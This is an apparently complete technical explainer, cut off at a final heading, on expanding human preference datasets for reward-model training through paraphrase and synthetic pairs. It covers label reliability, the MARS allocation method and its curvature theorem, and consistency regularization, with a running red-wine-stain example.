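# Data augmentation for preference datasets: paraphrase, back-translation, synthetic instructions and quality filtering

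## Preference data and why it is expanded

A preference dataset records which of two responses to the same prompt people prefer. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these datasets late in training, once a language model can write fluent text, to push it towards answers that people find helpful, accurate or safe. Someone has to read both responses before marking one, so pairs are slow and costly to collect. Many teams therefore start with a small human-labelled collection, called the seed set, and enlarge it by machine. They reword the responses, translate them into another language and back, or have a language model write new prompts and responses. This is called data augmentation, and an augmented pair is a preference pair produced this way without new human judgement.

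A prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The chosen response says to blot the stain with a clean cloth and rinse it in cold water. The rejected response says to wash the shirt hot, which tends to set the stain. The label records which response the annotator chose but doesn't record why. The annotator may have cared about the cold water or the blotting, or one answer may have sounded more confident. The reason matters for augmentation because it determines which words a program can safely change.

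People usually collect comparisons instead of example answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Comparisons can also be easier to give than scores. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still pick the better of two with confidence.

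### Who labels the pairs, and why there are so few

Annotators range from crowdworkers to senior professionals. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger open collections, with 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people independently judged each pair, rated how much better one response was, and explained why in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language-model tools. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, code to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead sought a wide range of opinions, with 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

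Labelling time depends on how much annotators have to read. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute for each judgement of helpfulness or harmlessness. For pairs of long research reports, the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) called for 10 to 15 minutes per annotator, with at least three annotators on each pair, so a single label takes at least half an hour of reading in total. Experts are scarcer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained 1,530 pairwise judgements from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. They valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, which also covers a similar number of rubric scores, and the lawyers donated much of that time. Even for everyday prompts, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) that a human-labelled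 pair costs about $1.30, compared with one or two cents for a synthetic one.

Preference labels also become outdated as the model changes. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, practitioners assume that the best pairs are "on-policy", meaning that the responses come from the model in training or a recent version of it. As training continues, old pairs compare answers the model would no longer give, so the team needs new ones. The same book notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with its full human preference data and a description of how it was collected. Many newcomers use no human data at all.

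Preference datasets can also lack contrasts between responses, even when they contain many pairs. A model can learn a preference from a pair only if the two responses differ on it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and put the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers clustered so tightly around secular and self-expressive values that they matched only 41% of the human preferences. If a grieving person would like a religious answer but both responses are secular, the label can't record that preference. Rewording can triple the number of pairs without adding any contrasts, which is one reason some teams generate new responses instead of transforming old ones.

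### From pairs to a trained model

Most methods for learning from pairs rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response to a prompt x has a score r, and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A reward model is a network that supplies the scores, often a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

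loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The difference in brackets is the margin. Suppose the reward model gives the blotting answer 2.0 and the hot-wash answer 1.0. The margin is 1.0, the probability that a person prefers blotting is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same preference probability as 2.0 and 1.0. Zhao proves more generally that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. So training a reward model on pairs provides evidence that blotting is better advice than a hot wash, but not that it is good advice.

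The slope of the loss gives a first idea of how much a wrong label affects training. Each pair pulls on the margin with a force of one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the label. At a margin of 1.0, a correctly labelled wine pair pulls the margin up with a force of 0.27, while the same pair with its label flipped pulls it down with a force of 0.73, so one mislabelled copy cancels nearly three correct ones. If 27% of the copies of this pair were mislabelled, training would settle at a margin of 1.0, and adding more copies in the same proportion would not change that.

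*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. In the older procedure, developers first fit a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, r, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a frozen starting copy, the reference model. This problem has a known solution, in which the best model gives each response its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for r. The score of a response is then β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so that term cancels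 when their scores are subtracted, and the resulting margin goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the blotting answer by 6 and lowered that of the hot-wash answer by 4. The margin is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1.0, and the loss is again 0.31.

Clumsy machine rewording in the chosen response is a greater risk with DPO than with a reward model, which only scores text. A DPO update raises the probability of the chosen text itself, word by word, so the model may learn to write the same clumsy phrasing.

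### Where the label of an augmented pair comes from

An augmented pair needs a preference label, but no human annotator has judged it. The label can come from the original pair, from the method used to build the new pair, or from a language model acting as judge.

A carried-over label is a human label kept after the text it applies to has been changed, on the assumption that the change did not affect the preference. Suppose a program rewords the chosen wine response as "Dab the stain with a clean cloth, then run cold water through it." The advice is the same, and anyone who preferred the original to a hot wash should prefer this too. If the program instead replaces "blot" with "rub", the wording looks harmless, but the advice is worse because rubbing works the wine into the fibres. Some annotators would still prefer rubbing and cold water to a hot wash, and others might call it a tie, but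 no annotator has compared the new pair. Even if the original preference holds, the pair now presents rubbing as part of a good answer.

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) express this assumption as an inequality. Their method takes 1,000 seed pairs and converts each response into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents it. It then compresses the embedding, adds a little random noise and decompresses the result. Each noisy copy keeps its original's label. They prove that, with high probability, an ideal reward function's margin on a copy is at least its margin on the original, minus one term that grows with the noise and another that grows with the compression error. The copied label is therefore safe when the original margin is large relative to these two terms, but can be wrong when the margin is small.

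Nobody can compute such a bound for a paraphrase, but the same reasoning applies. If a rewording can move each response's score by up to 0.4, the margin between two responses can shrink by up to 0.8, so a pair with a margin of 1.0 keeps its order and a pair with a margin of 0.5 may not. The trouble with "rub" is that changing one word can move the score much more than changing the whole sentence.

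A constructed label follows from how someone made the pair. For example, someone could change "cold" to "hot" in the good wine response and label the altered version as rejected. The training data in *RightDiff* (2026) include a code collection whose makers planted bugs in programs and labelled the broken versions as rejected. They also removed error comments and similar traces so that a model could not spot the broken program by its style. This precaution matters because every constructed label assumes that the flaw makes the response worse and is what distinguishes the two responses.

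Even a crude method can produce useful preference pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) marked a 3-billion-parameter model's response as chosen and the response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as rejected, without checking which was better. The smaller model sometimes gives the better response, so some of these labels are wrong. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs still matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 is an open model trained from the same starting checkpoint, but its preference data relied on GPT-4o to score the responses.

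In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 bold headings per answer before training to 81.1 afterwards, far more than in any response in the data. Training on pairs extrapolates whatever difference they contain. This is useful when the difference is quality, but if the method of constructing the pairs introduces an unintended difference, the model will learn that.

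A judge label comes from a language model that compares the two responses. It is the natural choice when both responses are new, because there is no human label to carry over and no planted flaw to rely on. For example, a model might answer the wine prompt twice, once recommending salt and once recommending white wine. Banerjee and colleagues had their judge compare each pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and took the majority verdict. Single votes matched the majority 92% of the time on helpfulness pairs and 88% on summaries.

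Those figures measure consistency, and Banerjee and colleagues point out that a consistent judge need not reflect human preferences. For example, a judge that always favoured the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Using a judge's labels assumes that it prefers what the people it replaces would have preferred. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for caution about GPT-4, which supplied the labels for two well-known earlier datasets. It reached only 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgements, and it tends to favour its own responses. Human labels are also unreliable, with annotators agreeing on only 63% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, but their errors do not all come from a single model.

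### From cropped clips to reworded text

Machine learning practitioners have long created training examples by altering existing ones and keeping their labels. Image classifiers train on cropped and flipped photographs, since a cropped photograph of a cat can still be labelled as a cat. Text classification adopted the idea with synonym swaps and round-trip translation, which rewords a text by translating it into another language and back. A film review stays favourable when "wonderful" becomes "marvellous". A class label usually remains correct after such small changes, but a preference label compares two texts, and a small change to either can make the label wrong.

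Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) report that *SURF* was the first method to apply data augmentation to reward learning. A teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour and says which is better. SURF then crops each clip to a random stretch, using the same length for both but choosing the starting points independently. It keeps the teacher's label because a person would probably feel the same way about slightly shifted or shortened clips. SURF also labels new pairs with the reward model's predictions where the model is at least 99% confident, so it mixes carried-over labels with labels that are close to judge labels.

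On a window-opening task, the combination needed 400 labelled comparisons to reach a level for which the underlying method needed 2,500. On a walking task, cropping alone also helped, but adding random noise to the robot's recorded states made learning worse, so the choice of transformation mattered. These results may not carry over to human labels, because the teacher was a script that ranked clips by the task's true reward. This made the experiments easy to score but left the assumption about people untested.

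For text, the steps follow a fixed order. A team first prepares the seed set and sets aside some human-labelled pairs for testing before any rewording begins, so that no copy of a test pair ends up in the training data. It then transforms the existing pairs or generates new ones, and filters out those whose labels look doubtful. It mixes the remaining pairs with the human pairs in some proportion and audits the mixture for annotator bias and toxic content that the expansion may have amplified. Finally, it trains a model and tests it against the human judgements it set aside, since a larger dataset is not evidence that the model matches human preferences any better.

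## Preparing the seed set and choosing which pairs to expand

Augmentation copies the mistakes in the seed set. If a program makes ten versions of every pair, one wrong label becomes ten wrong labels, so most of the checking has to happen before augmentation. A sensible order is to remove duplicates, split the data by prompt, set aside the test pairs, and then choose which of the remaining pairs to paraphrase.

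### Duplicates, splits and records

Duplicates need to be identified before the data is split so that they can be kept together. A program can easily find copies that differ only in case, spacing or punctuation. Finding near-copies, such as "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?" and "remove red wine from shirt", requires comparing overlapping word sequences or embeddings. Someone should choose the similarity cut-off by reading examples on either side of it.

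If three annotators judged the same two responses, a preference dataset may hold three almost identical rows, each recording a separate vote. Deleting two of them as duplicates discards the only direct evidence of how reliable the label is. It is better to merge the rows into one pair and keep the vote count, such as two to one. The merging step also has to recognise the same pair when the responses appear in the opposite order.

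Next, the team splits the data by prompt, keeping all pairs that share a prompt or a near-copy of it together in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by pair could put related comparisons in both sets, because annotators often compare several responses to one prompt. Suppose a prompt asks how to remove a stain, and annotators preferred blotting to salt and salt to a hot wash. A reward model gives each response a single score, so one that has fitted both pairs in training must also score blotting above a hot wash. Testing it on that third pair would not show how well it handles other questions.

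Splitting after augmentation is much worse. If a team makes four paraphrased copies of each of 1,000 seed pairs and puts a random tenth of the 5,000 rows in the test set, only about one test row in 10,000 will have all four of its other versions in the test set too. The rest will have at least one in the training set. Even with a single copy per pair, 90% of test rows would have their other version in training. For example, the original wine pair might be in the test set while the training set has the "Dab the stain" paraphrase with the same hot-wash answer. The model can then get the test pair right by remembering that the hot-wash answer lost. Measured accuracy may rise as the team adds paraphrases, even if the model learned nothing useful from them.

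The test pairs should stay exactly as the annotators saw them. If a test pair is reworded, its label still comes from the original wording, and the result depends partly on the paraphraser. The team should also keep test pairs out of the prompts it uses to generate new data, and tune its filters on a separate validation set. Holding out these pairs leaves fewer for the seed set, which is a problem when labels are scarce. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 test pairs and 1.5 points with 1,000. A team with only 1,000 labelled pairs can't have both a large seed set and a test set large enough to detect small improvements.

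Each pair also needs a record of who labelled it, its topic, and, where known, the dialects of the text and the annotator. Asking annotators about their dialect is safer than guessing it from their writing. Every augmented pair should inherit the identifier of its seed pair, so that the team can trace it back to the annotator. Otherwise, fifty doubtful labels from one annotator could turn into thousands of training pairs without anyone noticing.

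### Estimating which labels to trust

When several people have judged a pair, the split in their votes is the most direct estimate of how reliable its label is. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers have looked for signs of unreliable labels in how reward models respond to them.

*Secrets of RLHF Part II* (2024) describes an early method of this kind, which averages each pair's margin over ten reward models trained on the same data in different random orders. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, the average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. This means that the models, on average, scored the response the annotator had rejected higher than the chosen one, even after training on that label.

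The team then sorted the pairs by average margin and trained new models on one slice at a time. The lowest fifth made the models worse on validation data. The next fifth, with averages near zero, left them at about 50% accuracy, which is chance level. The remaining pairs helped. Flipping the labels in the lowest group also improved training, so many of those labels were probably wrong. But the tenth of the data with the largest margins did not produce the best model, so keeping only the clearest pairs is not a good rule.

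*Collaborative Reward Modeling* (2025) trains two reward models side by side and does this sorting during training. In each batch, each model selects the pairs it fits most easily, and the other model trains on them. This is meant to filter out wrong labels that one model has started to memorise but the other still fits poorly. With 40% of the labels deliberately corrupted, the method raised the RewardBench score by up to 9.94 points. Language models also did better when the reward model used to train them had learned from a cleaner subset of the pairs rather than all of them.

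Wrong labels are easier to detect when the noise is artificial than they are in practice. Random flips affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones, and a flipped label on an obvious comparison stands out. People make more of their mistakes on close comparisons, where a model also has trouble fitting correct labels.

Both methods also treat disagreement with the general pattern as a sign of error. Suppose 3% of annotators speak a particular dialect and prefer answers written in it. Models trained on everyone's labels will tend to predict the opposite preference, and a filter may then delete these annotators' labels as noise. The team can check for this using the annotator and dialect records. If the suspect pairs come mostly from one group, the team should ask more people from that group to label them before removing any.

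### Dividing the paraphrase budget

After dealing with the doubtful labels, the team has to decide how many paraphrases to make of each remaining pair. Uniform expansion, which gives every pair the same number, is simple, but it makes as many paraphrases of each comparison the reward model already gets right as of each difficult one.

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, instead give most to the pairs on which the reward model is least decided. Their method, also called MARS, starts by scoring both responses in every pair with the current reward model. If mᵢ is the margin of pair i, its share of the budget is:

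shareᵢ = exp(−τ|mᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(−τ|mⱼ|)

The sum in the denominator runs over all pairs, so the shares add up to one. The parameter τ controls how strongly the method favours pairs with small margins, and at τ = 0 every pair gets an equal share of the budget. MARS rewords both the chosen and the rejected responses and pairs every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one. It then retrains the reward model on the enlarged dataset, recalculates the margins and allocates a new budget.

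Suppose there are three pairs with margins of 0.1, 1.0 and 3.0, a budget of 30 paraphrases, and τ = 1. The exponentials are 0.905, 0.368 and 0.050, which give the following division. Rounding leaves one paraphrase unassigned.

| Margin | Share of budget | Paraphrases | Pairs after recombining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 68% | 20 | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| 1.0 | 28% | 8 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| 3.0 | 4% | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

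The first pair has ten paraphrases of each response. Including the originals, that makes eleven versions of each response and 121 possible pairs, all based on one human judgement. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of paraphrases, so recombining makes the division more uneven than the formula suggests. The first pair gets 68% of the budget but supplies 82% of the resulting 148 pairs. Uniform expansion would give each pair ten paraphrases, five per response, and turn it into 36 pairs.

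### How well MARS worked

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon tested MARS on three preference datasets, using 1,000 training pairs at a time. They used the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, and UltraFeedback for general instructions. They describe all three as human preference data, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, which is small by current standards. They compared MARS with no augmentation, uniform expansion and West-of-N, which generates new responses and ranks them with a reward model.

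MARS had the highest pairwise accuracy on all three datasets, but it led by more than one point only on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it reached 66% against 62% for the best alternative. It scored 81.3% on UltraFeedback, against 80.7% for the next best, and 60% on HH-RLHF, where it led by at most one point. With 1,000 test pairs, differences of a point or less could easily be chance.

The PKU-SafeRLHF result needs a check for leakage. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the evaluation uses the official test split but falls back to the training split if the local copy of the dataset has no test split. They don't report that this happened, but such a fallback can accidentally put training examples into the test. It would be safer for the program to stop with an error.

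They then used the reward models to train two small language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B, with reinforcement learning. A judge model compared the resulting answers in random order. The table gives the win rate for the models trained with MARS.

| Language model | Dataset | Against West-of-N | Against uniform expansion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HH-RLHF | 52% | 51% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 54% | 58% |
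| TinyLlama-1.1B | UltraFeedback | 55% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 52% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UltraFeedback | 54% | 52% |

MARS won all twelve comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be. The comparisons share reward models, datasets and a judge, so a quirk in any of these could affect several results. The judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has only three billion parameters, and its preferences may differ from people's. No comparison includes a language model trained with an unaugmented reward model, so we can't tell from them whether paraphrasing helped at this stage.

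It's also unclear how far these experiments tested concentrating on close pairs. They used τ = 0.1, which would change the shares in the worked example to 38%, 34% and 28%. Each round had a budget of 2,000 paraphrases for 1,000 pairs, an average of two per pair. In a separate analysis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a larger reward model to score the margins of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs and sorted the pairs by margin into five equal groups. The average margin ranged from 0.10 in the closest group to 2.74 in the clearest. If the margins during training were similar, the closest group would receive about 2.2 paraphrases per pair and the clearest about 1.7, both of which round to two.

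So MARS may have behaved much like uniform expansion in its own experiments. If so, its advantage could come from small differences in the allocation, from some other part of the training loop, or from chance. Running it with several values of τ, including zero, would help separate these explanations.

### The curvature theorem

The theoretical case for MARS concerns curvature, which measures how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the model's weights change. High curvature means the data determine the weights precisely, whereas with low curvature, quite different weights fit the data almost equally well.

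The theorem assumes a linear reward model, which calculates its score as a weighted sum of features φ of the prompt and response. A pair with margin m then contributes this much curvature:

c(m) · ψψᵀ, where c(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) and ψ = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)

The vector ψ is the difference between the features of the two responses, and the matrix ψψᵀ gives the directions in which the pair constrains the weights. The factor c is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.20 at 1.0 and 0.05 at 3.0. So if two pairs have equally large feature differences, the one with the smaller margin contributes more curvature.

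The theorem needs two further assumptions:

- Every original pair has a margin of at least γ_org in absolute size, and every augmented pair has a margin of at most γ_aug, which is smaller.
- In every direction, the average squared feature difference among the augmented pairs is at least β times that among the original pairs, for some β greater than zero.

If α is the fraction of original pairs in the combined dataset, then:

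curvature of the combined data ⪰ [α + (1 − α) · β · c(γ_aug) / c(γ_org)] × curvature of the original data

The symbol ⪰ means "at least as large in every direction". Under the first assumption, the factor is at most c(γ_org) for original pairs and at least c(γ_aug) for augmented ones. The second assumption makes the two sets of feature differences comparable. Averaging the two sets, weighted by their proportions, gives the result. With γ_org = 1.0 and γ_aug = 0.1, the ratio of the two factors is 1.27, so the theorem guarantees an increase in curvature only if β is above 0.79.

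Neither assumption fits MARS very well. MARS paraphrases original pairs with small margins, but under the first assumption there are none. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and describe such pairs as outliers in the original data. The second assumption is harder to satisfy when the budget is concentrated on fewer pairs, because their paraphrases tend to differ in the same few ways as the pairs themselves. If the original pairs vary in some direction and the augmented ones don't, no positive β exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

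Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the prediction on the five groups of HH-RLHF pairs and found that the average of c fell as margins grew, which follows directly from the formula. They also report that the groups with the smallest margins had more curvature in their weakest direction, but the plotted values are around 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a computer's rounding errors. The part of the model they analysed has about a thousand weights, and the 200 pairs in each group can't constrain them in every direction, so the true value is zero in each group.

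A more basic limitation is that curvature doesn't depend on which response is labelled as chosen. Swapping the two changes m to −m and ψ to −ψ, which leaves c(m) · ψψᵀ the same. The theorem would therefore give the same guarantee for a dataset in which every label was wrong. It covers how tightly the data constrain the weights, but not whether those weights are correct.

### Whether close pairs have unreliable labels

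Wrong labels are a particular danger for MARS because a small margin often indicates one. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, new models trained on the pairs with average margins near zero did no better than guessing, and MARS would give pairs like these the most paraphrases. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, also found that the margin between a preference model's two possible verdicts strongly correlates with whether its verdict is correct. This doesn't settle whether low-margin pairs are useful or mislabeled, because when a model disagrees with a label, the model may have something to learn or the label may be wrong.

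A small margin can arise in at least two ways. The two responses may be about equally good, so the label records little more than one annotator's taste. Or one response may be clearly better for a reason the reward model hasn't learned yet. For example, a model that hasn't learned about laundry might give nearly the same score to cold water and a hot wash, although most people would choose correctly. More examples could help in the second case, but in the first they train the model to strongly prefer one response based on a nearly arbitrary label.

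A small margin is more likely to indicate a real conflict in the data if the model has already trained on the pair. The ten models in *Secrets of RLHF Part II* had done so, and a margin that was still near zero therefore suggested a conflict. MARS calculates its first margins with an off-the-shelf reward model that scored close to chance on the test data, so a small margin at that stage mostly reflects the model's weakness on this kind of data. Conflict becomes a more likely explanation in later rounds, when the remaining close pairs are those whose margins stayed small despite training.

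MARS has some protection against the worst labels because its formula uses the absolute value of the margin. If an annotator marked the hot wash as better but the model scores the other response much higher, the margin might be −3.0. MARS then makes as few copies of the pair as it would for a margin of +3.0. But because it targets pairs whose margins are close to zero, it also makes few copies of correctly labeled pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

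Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for such mistakes directly. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to steer generation towards responses that the model scores wrongly, while trying to preserve whether each response should be preferred or rejected. A good answer should still be good, even though the reward model gives it a low score. This can find errors that no seed pair would expose, but it depends on the new responses still matching their preference labels.

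Paraphrasing makes a doubtful label more harmful because all the copies share the same error. Suppose the label on the first pair in the worked example has a 40% chance of being wrong. The 121 copies of that label, which make up 82% of the training pairs, then have a 40% chance of all being wrong, whereas errors in 121 independent judgements would largely cancel out.

A team can reduce labelling errors by asking more people to judge each pair. If each annotator is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time. A split vote also shows which pairs are too uncertain to copy many times. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per label, two extra votes on each of the 100 closest pairs would cost $260. The team could then paraphrase the pairs on which annotators agree but the model is undecided, and limit the number of copies made from any one judgement.

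Some methods emphasise difficult pairs without creating copies. *APLOT* (2025) changes the loss so that the reward model must separate some pairs by a wider margin than others, depending on how similar the responses are and how far apart the model already scores them. Ru, Huang and Zhang argue in *RMO* that a poor distribution of margins gives the model a weak training signal, so they reshape that distribution for methods such as DPO. Neither approach introduces paraphrasing errors, but a mislabelled pair can still harm training if the method gives it extra weight.

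The second version of *MARS* (2026), now subtitled *Margin and Semantic-Aware Data Augmentation for Reward Modeling*, goes some way towards separating close calls from gaps in the model's knowledge. It still gives priority to pairs with small margins, but adds a second step that uses semantic distance, a measure of how much two texts differ in meaning, to sharpen the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. It also reports improvements with several reward models and on two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and AlpacaEval. Its abstract no longer includes the theoretical guarantees mentioned in the first version's abstract.

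Semantic distance should help with pairs whose responses give the same advice in different words, where a small margin is probably correct. It helps less when two answers differ in substance but are equally good. For example, one response might recommend salt for the wine stain and the other white wine. Annotators may have no clear preference between them even though their meanings are far apart.

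## Paraphrasing responses

The most direct way to expand a preference pair is to have a language model reword its responses and keep the human label. For the wine pair, a program asks the model to rephrase the blotting answer without changing its meaning, then does the same for the hot-wash answer in a separate call. With one paraphrase of each response, pairing every version of one answer with every version of the other, as MARS does, gives four pairs with the same label: the original pair, two that combine an original with a paraphrase, and one made of two paraphrases.

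Paraphrasing responses is meant to make the reward model depend less on wording. If "blot" appears only in preferred answers, the model may learn to reward the word instead of the advice. Adding versions that say "dab" or "press with a towel", each paired with the same rejected answer recommending a hot wash, makes that less likely.

### Choosing what to reword

A team could reword the prompt, the responses or both. In preliminary experiments for *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrasing prompts worked less well than paraphrasing responses. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that paraphrasing can loosen a prompt's constraints. If "in two sentences" becomes "briefly", a three-sentence answer that lost for being too long may now be acceptable, and the label given for the original prompt may no longer be correct.

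The same model should reword both the chosen and the rejected responses, using the same instruction. If only the chosen responses were reworded, every paraphrase would be on the winning side, and the reward model could lower its loss by learning to recognise the paraphraser's style. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings shows how strongly a model can pick up an accidental difference like this. With one paraphrase of each response, there are four possible pairs. The paraphrase wins in one pair and loses in another, and the remaining two pairs contain either two originals or two paraphrases, so being a paraphrase does not predict which response wins.

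Teams also have to decide how much the wording may change. A complete rewrite teaches the reward model more than swapping a few synonyms does, but it is also more likely to change the meaning. Wu and colleagues told Llama-3-70B-Instruct to keep the style and exactly the same meaning. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response, "Dolphin and shark", became "Shark and dolphin", and the rejected one, a list of sharks, whales and dolphins, became a longer sentence with the same three animals. The preference label presumably still holds because the rejected answer still names one animal too many, a flaw that would have disappeared if the paraphrase had cut the list to two.

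Other methods change the style on purpose. In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) told the model to keep the result and the reasoning for maths problems but to write "with your own speaking style". This suits their goal of turning answers from other sources into text that the model in training might have written.

### When the label does not carry over

A paraphrase can keep every fact and still lose the quality that people preferred, most often its tone. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which someone tells an assistant that they feel much better when they get drunk. The preferred reply begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" and suggests breathing exercises. GPT-4o's paraphrase makes the same suggestion but begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which an annotator comparing replies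 for harmlessness could reasonably find flippant. The paper presents the paraphrase as meaning-preserving, and its substance is unchanged, but people might now prefer a different reply.

Paraphrasing can also remove the reason for a preference by changing a response's length. If an annotator chose a response because it was short, a paraphraser may add a polite opening and a closing offer of help. It may also tighten an answer that was rejected for rambling. Some preferences depend on the exact words, as with a slogan, a poem or a contract clause. If an annotator liked an answer for its dialect, a paraphraser that writes standard English will erase that difference. The label doesn't include these reasons, but a program can leave out prompts that ask for a particular form and reject paraphrases whose length has changed by more than, say, a fifth.

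Reviewers need to check whether people would still prefer the same response after paraphrasing, which they can't tell by comparing each paraphrase with its original. They should see the two reworded responses together, without the label, and pick one. They should also judge some unaltered pairs this way. If they reproduce the old label on 80% of the originals and 74% of the paraphrased pairs, rewording has lowered agreement by about six percentage points, and ordinary disagreement between people accounts for the other 20 points of mismatch. The sample needs to be fairly large. If reviewers find no failures in 40 pairs, the true failure rate could still be 7%, and it takes about 300 pairs without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

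Paraphrases of maths solutions are easier to check, because a program can compare the final answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for paraphrased solutions to problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of maths questions with worked answers. Llama-3-8B kept the original answer in 91% of the chosen responses and 87% of the rejected ones, while Mistral-7B kept it in 78% and 75%. Some of these failures may be harmless changes of format, since the program looked for a number after a fixed phrase. But where the answer really changed, a chosen solution is now wrong, and a rejected one may now be right, because a model asked to rewrite a faulty calculation sometimes corrects it. If failures in chosen and rejected responses were independent, Mistral would have kept both answers in 59% of the pairs.

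These models were small, and current ones should do much better on arithmetic. The maths check is still a reason for caution when paraphrasing ordinary advice, where the content could change just as much without producing a wrong number that a program could detect.

### Extra examples or a penalty on score differences

Reward models are sensitive to wording. Wu and colleagues built the reWordBench test set by altering RewardBench in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors, round-trip translation and stray quotation marks. When they paraphrased both the prompts and the responses, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then one of the leading open reward models, fell from 91% to 75%, and that of InternLM2-20B-Reward fell from 88% to 80%. They checked a small number of the altered texts by hand and found them reasonable, but some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that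 changed which response was better.

They then compared two ways of training on paraphrases. Their training set, HelpSteer2, has human scores for each response instead of a choice between two, so the reward model learns by regression. Let s be the human score for response y, and let y′ be its paraphrase. Data augmentation treats the paraphrase as another example with the same score:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

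The alternative, consistency regularization, adds a penalty when the two versions receive different scores:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The weight α sets how much consistency counts relative to accuracy. Wu and colleagues used α = 10. Suppose annotators gave the blotting answer a score of 4.0, and that reward model A scores the original exactly right and the paraphrase slightly too low, while reward model B scores both versions 0.8 too low.

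| | Original | Paraphrase | Augmentation loss | Loss with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| Model B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

Augmentation favours model A by a wide margin, and the penalty favours model B, although B is further from the human score on both texts. If the scores were perfect, both losses would be zero and the choice wouldn't matter. When they are imperfect, a large α favours scores that agree with each other over scores that agree with people.

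Because the penalty doesn't use human scores, a team could apply it to responses that nobody has judged. It still relies on the two versions deserving the same score, so a flippant paraphrase does as much damage as it does in augmentation.

For preference pairs, the same term can be added to the Bradley-Terry loss once for each response. This may be stricter than necessary, because if paraphrasing makes both answers a little clumsy and lowers both scores by 0.5, the term penalises both changes even though the margin is the same. Penalising the change in margin instead would avoid this. Wu and colleagues' tests similarly focus on whether the ranking holds, but they didn't train on preference pairs, so their results are indirect evidence about how either penalty would work there.

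### What training on paraphrases did to accuracy

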